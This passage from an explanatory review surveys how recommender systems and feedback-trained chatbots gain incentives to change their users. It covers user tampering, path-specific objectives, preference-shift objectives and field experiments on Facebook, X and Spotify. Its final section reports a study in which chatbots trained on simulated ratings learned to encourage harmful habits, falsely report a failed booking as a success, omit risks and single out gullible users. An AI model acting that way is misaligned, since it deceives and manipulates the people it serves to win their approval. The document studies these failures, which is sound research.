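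Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a node X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, a chain runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to her clicks. The posts come too late to affect her original opinions, so no chain passes through those, even though the system would score better if it could choose them.

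If the diagram has no chain, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. A chain implies, by the theorem, only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, so the diagram can't show that a particular recommender gains by changing anyone, or how much. The test also depends on the designer having drawn all the arrows.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's later opinions then don't affect the reward. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommendations influenced her. Ordinary logs mix in the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one the site offered.

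### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies this analysis to the kind of recommender that companies have begun to use. These systems usually represent users by their recent behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a node for the user's interests. With that node added, the diagram shows a path from each recommendation through those interests to later rewards.

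Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting users' interests. A system *exploits* user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have taught it if recommendations had no effect on interests. This definition is broad enough to include a recommender that holds back lurid stories because they put readers off the site's other articles.

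Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the function that computes its reward. A site that gets one point per click keeps the same reward function however much its users change. Several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity they protect has no effect on what the system observes next, but a user's interests do affect her clicks. Rewarding predicted clicks avoids this problem, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model making the predictions can go out of date, so a user who became interested in politics on her own would continue to see little of it.

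The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The other users are a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. Each right-wing post multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users. This simplifies a finding from field research that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

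Tampering could increase total clicks. If the factor were always 1.1, 30 left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. Showing her seven right-wing posts first would get only 0.7 clicks on average but would raise her to the ceiling. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.999 learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rules did not let it polarize the centrist, and it mostly recommended what he already liked. It used the same strategy on four users it had not been trained on.

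The agent observed only counts of recommendations and clicks, so it had to discover the effect from those. It showed right-wing posts to left-wing users, which is hard to explain unless it was exploiting that effect. But tampering brought little benefit, since a crude baseline did about as well by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then always choosing the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training led to the polarizing policy even though a safer one was about as good. However, the baseline isn't a clean comparison, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side and also polarize the user.

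The agent was trained with a simple form of Q-learning, chosen because it provably converges to the best policy. But the proof requires the agent to observe everything that affects the next state, and here the user's interests are hidden from it. The agent may therefore not have found the best policy.

One proposed safer design combines several models, each representing a different party, and uses reinforcement learning for every party except the user. But video makers, for example, also gain when viewers develop a lasting taste for their work, so a model trained on their behalf could still increase its reward by changing the user's interests.

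### Scoring actions as if the user had not changed

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the diagram into a training method. They call part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to specify what that part should be and manipulating it could easily do harm. A reader's political beliefs are a plausible example. The designer can give the system no credit for changing those beliefs without having to decide which beliefs are desirable.

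The method works as follows:

1. The designer divides the state into a delicate part Z, such as the reader's opinions, and the rest.
2. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how Z would develop after it.
3. For each action it could take, the system calculates the total reward, using the estimated values of Z in place of the ones the action would cause.
4. The system takes the action with the highest total.

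If ā is the default action, an action a receives the score U(a, Z_ā), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses U(a, Z_a). The estimate of Z can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule about how opinions usually develop, or holding Z at a fixed value. It must not depend on the action being scored, because the system could then raise its score by influencing Z.

Suppose a reader will visit a news site twice. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a football story and a 30% chance of clicking on a lurid one. Seeing a lurid story would change her tastes, raising her chance of clicking on another at her next visit to 80%. The default action is to show football, which does not change her tastes.

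| First story | Clicks, first visit | Clicks, second visit | Ordinary score | Second visit, tastes held | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lurid | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours showing the lurid story first because it makes the reader easier to please on her second visit. Under the path-specific objective, the second visit counts for 0.5 whichever story comes first, so showing the lurid story first loses clicks without any later gain to make up for them.

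Now suppose she starts with a 60% chance of clicking on the lurid story. With her tastes held fixed, showing it first scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and showing football first scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The system therefore shows the lurid story, and her tastes change anyway. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes that change.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. The delicate state must be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, and cite an objection by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman that a system may influence a delicate state systematically even without an incentive to do so. For example, the content that most interests someone with a certain world-view might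 also radicalize them.

A system with no incentive to change preferences can still respond to changes that have already happened. In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but if he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. A recommender that started each visit from the reader's current tastes would similarly adapt to a new interest, whatever had caused it.

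Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, treating readers' interests as delicate. They changed only the scores that population-based training used to select recommenders. They estimated the undisturbed interests in three ways, all of which reduced the drift without meaningfully lowering accuracy or adding more than 15% to training time. Simulating a random recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

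Readers' interests still drifted under the site's rules, even with a random recommender. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. This happened because swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows readers the same topic more often.

The designers considered it fine for a site to win loyalty through good service, so they didn't treat loyalty as delicate. As a result, the method had no noticeable effect on how fast loyalty changed, and the recommenders could still gain by driving away readers who were hard to predict.

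On a real site, the path-specific score would be difficult to calculate. An A/B test can measure what happens when readers see a lurid story, but not how often they would click later if they had seen it and their tastes had developed as if they hadn't. Except for effects over a single step, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions. The company needs a simulation, and if the simulation is wrong, the company's recommendations will be worse. But even a bad estimate removes the incentive to influence readers' tastes, as long as the system's actions can't affect the estimate.

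### Which preferences should do the scoring

The path-specific objective also depends on the preferences the designer holds fixed, and the person may later reject them. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). When a system takes action a in state s, the state and the person's cognitive state θ both change, with probabilities

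T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A person's cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can be bad by her present standards and good by her later ones. An ordinary decision process has only one θ. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to choose which of those functions count.

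In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He values being shown them at −100 before he is converted and at +100 afterward. If the system doesn't show them, he returns to his natural state. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him.

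In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his reward under his new preferences is −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

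| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts Bob, given at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet |
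| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Shows clickbait that costs trust later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires that judgment, and can still move the person away from the chosen set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Allows only inaction in Bob's case |

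They also prove a result for simple cases where only one change of preferences is possible and it is irreversible. Causing the change always yields more total real-time reward if the horizon is long enough and the person's average reward afterwards can be higher than the best average available without it. This holds however bad the change is according to the original preferences, because the later gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss.

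ParetoUD, a proposed objective, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. Unlike a ban on influence, this allows a system to change someone's preferences if she would approve under all the preferences she could come to have.

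Those possible selves include ones that the system could create but never will. Suppose it could turn the earlier reader, who has a mistaken belief about a medicine, into a fanatic who would object to the article that corrects her. That fanatic could veto showing her the article, even if the system would never make her into one. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves can veto what it does.

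The path-specific objective has some of the same problems, because holding preferences at their starting point resembles initial reward, and simulating a default policy resembles natural shifts reward. If the starting point for each decision is Derek's present preferences, a system using this objective will still encourage him to become a poet, but will stop once he hates it.

### Side effects, baselines and legitimate influence

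People who favour blocking the path have a good answer to Derek's case. His assistant gains from his becoming a poet, which he wanted, but not from his coming to hate it, so by the path test it has no incentive to change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes side effects. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would without the system.

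Under the narrower definition, the designer doesn't have to decide how people should turn out, as they would if the system also had to control its side effects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. If so, removing the system's incentive to influence people would remove much of the danger. But people may find it harder to resist one system that chooses most of what they read for years than many competing influences.

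The best argument for penalizing distance from a baseline is that a reader's tastes can narrow just as much when nothing rewards the narrowing. The path-specific objective still lets the system show her the lurid story that she is 60% likely to click on, whereas a large enough penalty on the change in her tastes would prevent this. A designer could also combine the two methods. The penalty would then only have to outweigh the extra clicks the story gets from her present tastes, because the path-specific objective already excludes the later gain from changing them.

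But a baseline can preserve preferences that should change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose judgments about who should receive a kidney shifted over time. It argues that an AI system should follow some shifts, such as those toward well-formed preferences, and perhaps ignore others, such as those that occur when people stop weighing all the information. Some people may not have settled preferences yet, so their first answers would make a poor baseline.

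An assistant with an outdated model of someone's preferences can also pull her back towards her old ones, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), each user has an assistant that gradually updates its model of her values, and its influence pulls her towards that model. Suppose that at each step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards her values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the model. If she changes her mind while the model still reflects her old view, and nothing else influences her, she ends up keeping a share λ / (λ + α) of the change. With λ = 0.05 and α = 0.15, she keeps a quarter of it. If the model is frozen, as in some methods for removing the incentive to influence preferences, she eventually keeps none.

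Others hold that designers can't avoid judging some influence on its merits. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people is the main purpose of some systems, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. They also note that the same reward functions can describe influence that seems benign. If Bob hated exercise and the system could get him to love it, many people would call the influence help. A formula that uses only the reward functions can't tell the two cases apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that helping someone whose informed preferences change raises the question of which changes are legitimate.

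Some recent work tries to define what makes influence legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies AI responses partly by whether they distort a user's value judgments, for example by giving a confident moral verdict that she adopts uncritically. This criterion covers how the influence works as well as its outcome, but applying it still requires someone to judge which values are authentically hers.

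Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences develop over time. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict with one another. They say changes in preferences should be coherent, grounded in good information and endorsed on reflection, and the system should leave people empowered and stay within limits that guard against manipulation. They would allow some deliberate influence, arguing that schools and public health services already shape preferences on purpose, often with good reason.

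Reflective endorsement is hard to test, partly because asking can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite experiments in which people were more favourable to a medical treatment when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of death rates. A system's influence can also lead people to endorse that influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health, so it reassures her and supports her bad diet. She ends up content and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

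If the assistant soothed Alice by hiding the risks, her new preferences would not meet Kanwal and Tran's requirement of good information. If it told her the truth and she stopped caring, that requirement would not rule out the change. The designer would still have to decide whether to count her earlier or her later judgment.

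## Measured effects of recommender platforms on their users

Most of the evidence so far that recommenders change what people want came from simulated users. Experiments on real platforms have measured several different effects. A recommender may change what people click on, what they believe or prefer, or how predictable they are. These effects can occur separately, since people can click on different things without changing their minds, or change their politics without becoming easier to predict. None of them would show that training favoured the recommender because it caused them. There is good evidence about consumption and a fair amount about political beliefs, but much less about predictability or whether training selects for these effects.

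### Influence over clicks

Performative power (P) is the most that a platform could change its users' data. Hardt and colleagues propose putting a lower bound on it by measuring the effect of one simple action, swapping the first two items on a page.

Suppose a platform scores every item for each viewer and shows the two highest-scoring items in order. If those two scores never differ by more than δ, the platform could swap the items for every viewer by changing its scores by no more than δ. Let β be the average effect of the swap on whether a viewer consumes the item that originally came first. If each viewer responds only to what she herself is shown, then P ≥ β.

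This lets researchers reuse older findings. In 2015, Narayanan and Kalyanam estimated how an advertisement's position on a page of search results affects its clicks. An ad in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in the second, or about one extra click in 200 showings. The second slot averages 0.023 clicks per showing, so this is a 21% gain.

The effect is much larger for ordinary search results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured it in *An engine not a camera* without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks with it, almost all on Google.

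Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by 63%. A one-place demotion combined with a shopping box and ads above the results reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither. Pages with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the data, so this figure is less certain. The study's volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain.

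In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks. If a search engine ranked results by predicted clicks, its predictions would therefore tend to come true, even if it put the second-best result on top. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. Google's own order still did better than the alternatives, because the result it ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

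These results don't show that Google changed anyone's preferences. The analysis assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect what the same person does on the next, and the researchers kept the changes small to make this plausible. They measured only how the arrangement of a page affected clicks on that page. The results also can't be used to estimate the most a firm could gain by steering people, because Proposition 1 needs an upper bound on performative power and experiments of this kind give lower bounds.

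### Narrower listening

Recommendations can also change the range of things people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment on Spotify. One group of listeners got podcast recommendations based on the music they had played, while the other got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background.

In an experiment, personalized recommendations raised the number of podcast streams by 28.9%. They reduced the diversity of what the average individual listened to by 11.5%, but diversity across the whole group rose by 6% because listeners became less like one another. Listening also changed somewhat in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't touched, which suggests that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own.

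People's listening can become less varied without their tastes narrowing. A listener who finds a history podcast she loves, for example, may stop sampling comedy and business shows because she no longer needs to. The comparison is also with listeners who were shown a list of popular podcasts, which may have made their listening more varied than it would have been with no recommendations.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

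The largest experiments on beliefs took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a three-month study, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen volunteers on both platforms.

After the change, people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, and fewer uncivil posts. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds on Facebook, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found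 no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far people's positions on issues diverged, or on *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

Participants with a chronological feed could still encounter recommenders on other sites. Some moved to those sites, and Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

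Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly. For three months, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated participant's political leaning. Such content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. Across 23,377 participants, the change had no measurable effect on any of the eight measures of political attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

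The treated group engaged less with like-minded posts in total, but only because they saw fewer of them. They were more likely to engage with the ones they did see. This is evidence about tastes as well as opinions. If three months of seeing fewer like-minded posts had made people less interested in them, the rate of engagement per post seen would probably have fallen.

The intervention removed few political posts, because politics is a small part of Facebook. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Removing a third of these like-minded political posts would change roughly one post in eighty in the feed. Nyhan and colleagues also demoted non-political posts, reasoning that a friend's holiday pictures can convey political identity too. But if people are persuaded mainly by political arguments, it isn't surprising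 that the intervention had little effect.

A third experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). It also detected no change in political opinions.

The academics controlled the analysis and Meta had no right to block publication, but Meta's involvement has drawn some criticism. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

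### Switching the algorithm on

All the Facebook and Instagram participants who got a chronological feed had previously used the algorithmic one. If the algorithm had already changed them in lasting ways, removing it for three months would not reveal those changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test for this because some X users had chosen the chronological feed themselves.

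In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

For people who started on the chronological feed, being switched to the algorithm had these effects:

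| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The users moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news. Their party allegiance and affective polarization did not change.

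Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. This group was three times as large, so a small sample can't explain why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations. People who were switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and they still follow these accounts after the algorithm is turned off. Their chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This part of the evidence comes from a small subset of participants who installed a browser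 extension, and the estimate of 9 percentage points has a wide confidence interval, from 2.6 to 15.5.

This is auto-induced distributional shift because the algorithm's earlier output had changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts supply much of the material X uses to build their feeds. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so an influx of different users can't explain the change.

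It is less clear whether people's *preferences* changed. Some may always have liked conservative activists but not known about these accounts, just as the viewers in the bedtime campaign may already have liked celebrity videos. An existing taste doesn't explain why their answers about Trump and Ukraine changed, but new information, accurate or not, can change people's answers without changing their preferences.

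Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm from people who never change the default. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. The effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

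### Making the feed worse on purpose

Experimenters can also change the content of a feed themselves instead of comparing the feeds a company offers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. The extension found posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, users shown less of this content felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users shown more felt about 2 points colder.

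So affective polarization can change within days, even though it didn't during the other, seven-week study on X. The results are compatible because the reranking targeted the posts most likely to affect polarization. A platform's ordinary feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, and the effects of some of these differences may cancel out.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. Some participants got balanced recommendations, and others got recommendations that leaned heavily to one side. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little consistent effect on their policy views. The exposure was brief, and participants had no history on the site and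 no creators they had followed for years.

### What the null results count against

These studies are evidence against the claim that feed ranking rapidly turns ordinary users into extremists. If it did, people randomly assigned to a different feed for three months during a bitter election should have diverged visibly from the rest, and they did not. The studies also count against models in which users are very easily influenced. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a handful of posts from the other side could nearly double a user's chance of clicking on posts from her own side. The real studies found no change that fast, though they measured attitudes rather than this click rate.

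These results are much weaker evidence against slow change. Suppose a feed moves people by 0.03 standard deviations every three months. The Facebook study would have missed this, since it could rule out only effects at least four times as large. If the effect kept accumulating, the total after five years would be 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 73rd. There is no particular reason to expect that, because the effects of persuasion often fade, but a three-month experiment can't show whether it would happen.

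These experiments changed the feeds of individuals, so they also cannot detect effects that work through other people. A participant with a chronological feed still had friends with algorithmic feeds, and those friends' posts and conversation reflected what the algorithm had shown them. If a platform changed the feed for everybody, the friends' posts and conversation would change too. The effect of a recommender on a country may therefore be larger than its effect on a participant, or smaller if people push back against one another.

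User-level experiments can also miss changes in how creators behave. A video maker won't change her style because a few thousand viewers are in an experiment, but she may if the platform changes its ranking for everyone. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward creators for consistency, so that their audiences and the popularity of their videos become easier to forecast. Viewers would then become more predictable without the recommender acting on them individually, and both arms of a user-level experiment would see the same videos.

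Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have found somewhat more evidence of political effects. In a 2018 study cited by Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a 2020 study, people who deactivated it for six weeks before the election reported fewer net votes for Trump, although the result missed the preset significance threshold. This fits the idea that the accounts people follow keep influencing them after the algorithm is removed. However, deactivation also removes friends, groups and advertisements, so these experiments can't isolate the recommender's effect.

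### Whether users become easier to predict

None of the experiments above measured whether recommenders gain by making people predictable, which is the central claim of this subject. Political attitudes are a poor substitute, because the people whom X's algorithm made more conservative may have become easier to predict, harder to predict, or neither. Hardt and colleagues discuss steering people towards more predictable behaviour only as a consequence of their theory, not as an observed effect.

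The Spotify result comes closest to showing that a recommender makes its users more predictable. Individual listeners played fewer kinds of podcast, while listeners as a group became more varied. This probably makes a listener easier to predict for a system that knows her history, though she may be harder to predict for one that doesn't. Spotify does know her history, so the finding is at least in the direction the theory predicts. But any successful personalization would produce the same result, even if it left listeners' tastes unchanged.

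A company's own accuracy figures wouldn't show whether its platform changes its users, because accuracy can also differ when only the page changes. Google's top result gets more clicks in first place than the second result does when the two are swapped, so someone who always predicted a click on whichever result came first would be right more often under Google's order, even with the same users.

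A proper test, like the one for changed preferences, would give groups different feeds and later show them the same slates. The platform would then train a new predictor for each group on an equal number of choices, because a recommender usually has more data on the people it has been personalizing for. If one group's predictor had a lower loss on choices it wasn't trained on, that group would have become more predictable. Suppose one group picked its usual favourite from a pair 80% of the time and the other 75%. The log losses of the best forecasts would be 0.50 and 0.56, a difference that a platform with thousands of users in each group could easily detect.

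### Platforms that train for later engagement

A company's training method determines whether its recommender was *selected* for changing people, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish about it. Several companies have described systems that credit a recommendation for more than the immediate click.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a production recommender at YouTube trained with REINFORCE. The system credits each recommendation with what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to reward a video that leads to an evening of watching, but hardly long enough to reward a change in the user's tastes that benefits the recommender only after a month.

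Some platforms design recommenders around users' longer-term behavior. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that trains the recommender to shorten the time until users come back. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify designed for listening habits that develop over months, and reports that it did better in A/B tests than one trained on short-term measures.

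These methods can reveal an incentive that myopic training would hide, but they reward the recommender when users listen or return, not directly for making users predictable. Better recommendations or changes in the listeners would explain the gains in the A/B tests equally well.

The studies of political attitudes don't resolve this, because none varied how the algorithm was trained. X's algorithm favoured posts that were already popular. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. A myopic system that ranked posts by expected engagement could easily have produced the same feed, and the same change in whom people followed, without gaining anything from that change. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers, so an outsider may not know which system was being tested.

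A company could separate these possibilities by training two recommenders on the same logs, one with a discount factor of zero and one that also counts the following months, and randomly assigning users to them. If the second recommender changed its users more, even after adjusting for how much they used it, that would be evidence that it was pursuing the incentive. Spotify's comparison of short-term and long-term training already had much of this design, but it measured success by how much people listened.

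## Language models trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot can influence its score more directly than a recommender can, because it writes to the person who will judge it. Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators compare replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Some companies also train on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These ratings are free, and a model that users like is good for business.

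Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a quarrel with her sister was her own fault, and she suspects that it was. Write V(a, u) for the rating that reply a gets from someone in state of mind u. If u₀ is her state of mind before reading the reply and u_a is her state of mind afterwards, her rating is

V(a, u_a) = V(a, u₀) + [V(a, u_a) − V(a, u₀)].

The first term is the rating she would have given the reply by the standards she held when she asked. The term in brackets is the rating gained by changing those standards. A balanced reply might get 6 out of 10 by both her old standards and her new ones. A reply that blames the sister might get only 5 by her old standards, but it convinces her, and she gives it an 8. Training on her rating favours the second reply, although three of its eight points come from changing her mind.

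As with the bank forecast, the effect comes before the score, so neither a discount factor of zero nor MONA removes this incentive. A slower change, such as getting her used to constant agreement over months, increases the model's reward only if training or an outer loop counts her later ratings.

A chatbot may also change its users in ways that don't improve its ratings. And it can change future training data without changing any rater, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

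### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users whose approval is easy to win by harmful means. They call such users *gameable*. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and other language models played the users. Each round of training went as follows:

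1. The chatbot talked with many simulated users.
2. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons, made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

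They began with users who were all gameable, in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success or put the user off booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
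| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model at first behaved well almost everywhere. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

These settings reward different behavior. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, so the model only had to give it to them. The booking users came to believe something false about their ticket, but they still wanted the same ticket.

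The advice setting is the best example of a rewarded shift. The first reply affected whether the user went ahead, and users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. KTO trained the model on every reply in a well-rated conversation, so the first reply got credit for the later rating. However, the researchers had written the good experience into the simulation, and they call this unrealistic. The experiment shows that ordinary training can exploit such an effect if it exists, but doesn't measure how common such effects are.

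Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", a term they think suits deeper and more lasting changes in users, such as changes in their values.

### When few users are susceptible

Most people who ask for help with a harmful habit probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

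Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Selecting conversations with extreme ratings may help explain how such a small group had this much influence. Suppose the 62 highest-rated of 1,000 conversations count as thumbs-up examples, and 20 of the 1,000 are with gameable users. If encouraging those users earns the highest ratings, their conversations make up almost a third of the thumbs-up examples.

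The model also learned to target gameable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, the profiles of gameable and other users differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to target users with the gameable group's colour even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which made the pattern easier to find than if only 2% had been.

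Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn only what works on annotators on average. A chatbot has much more information about a user, from her own messages and any memory it keeps of her.

### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This didn't help much, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

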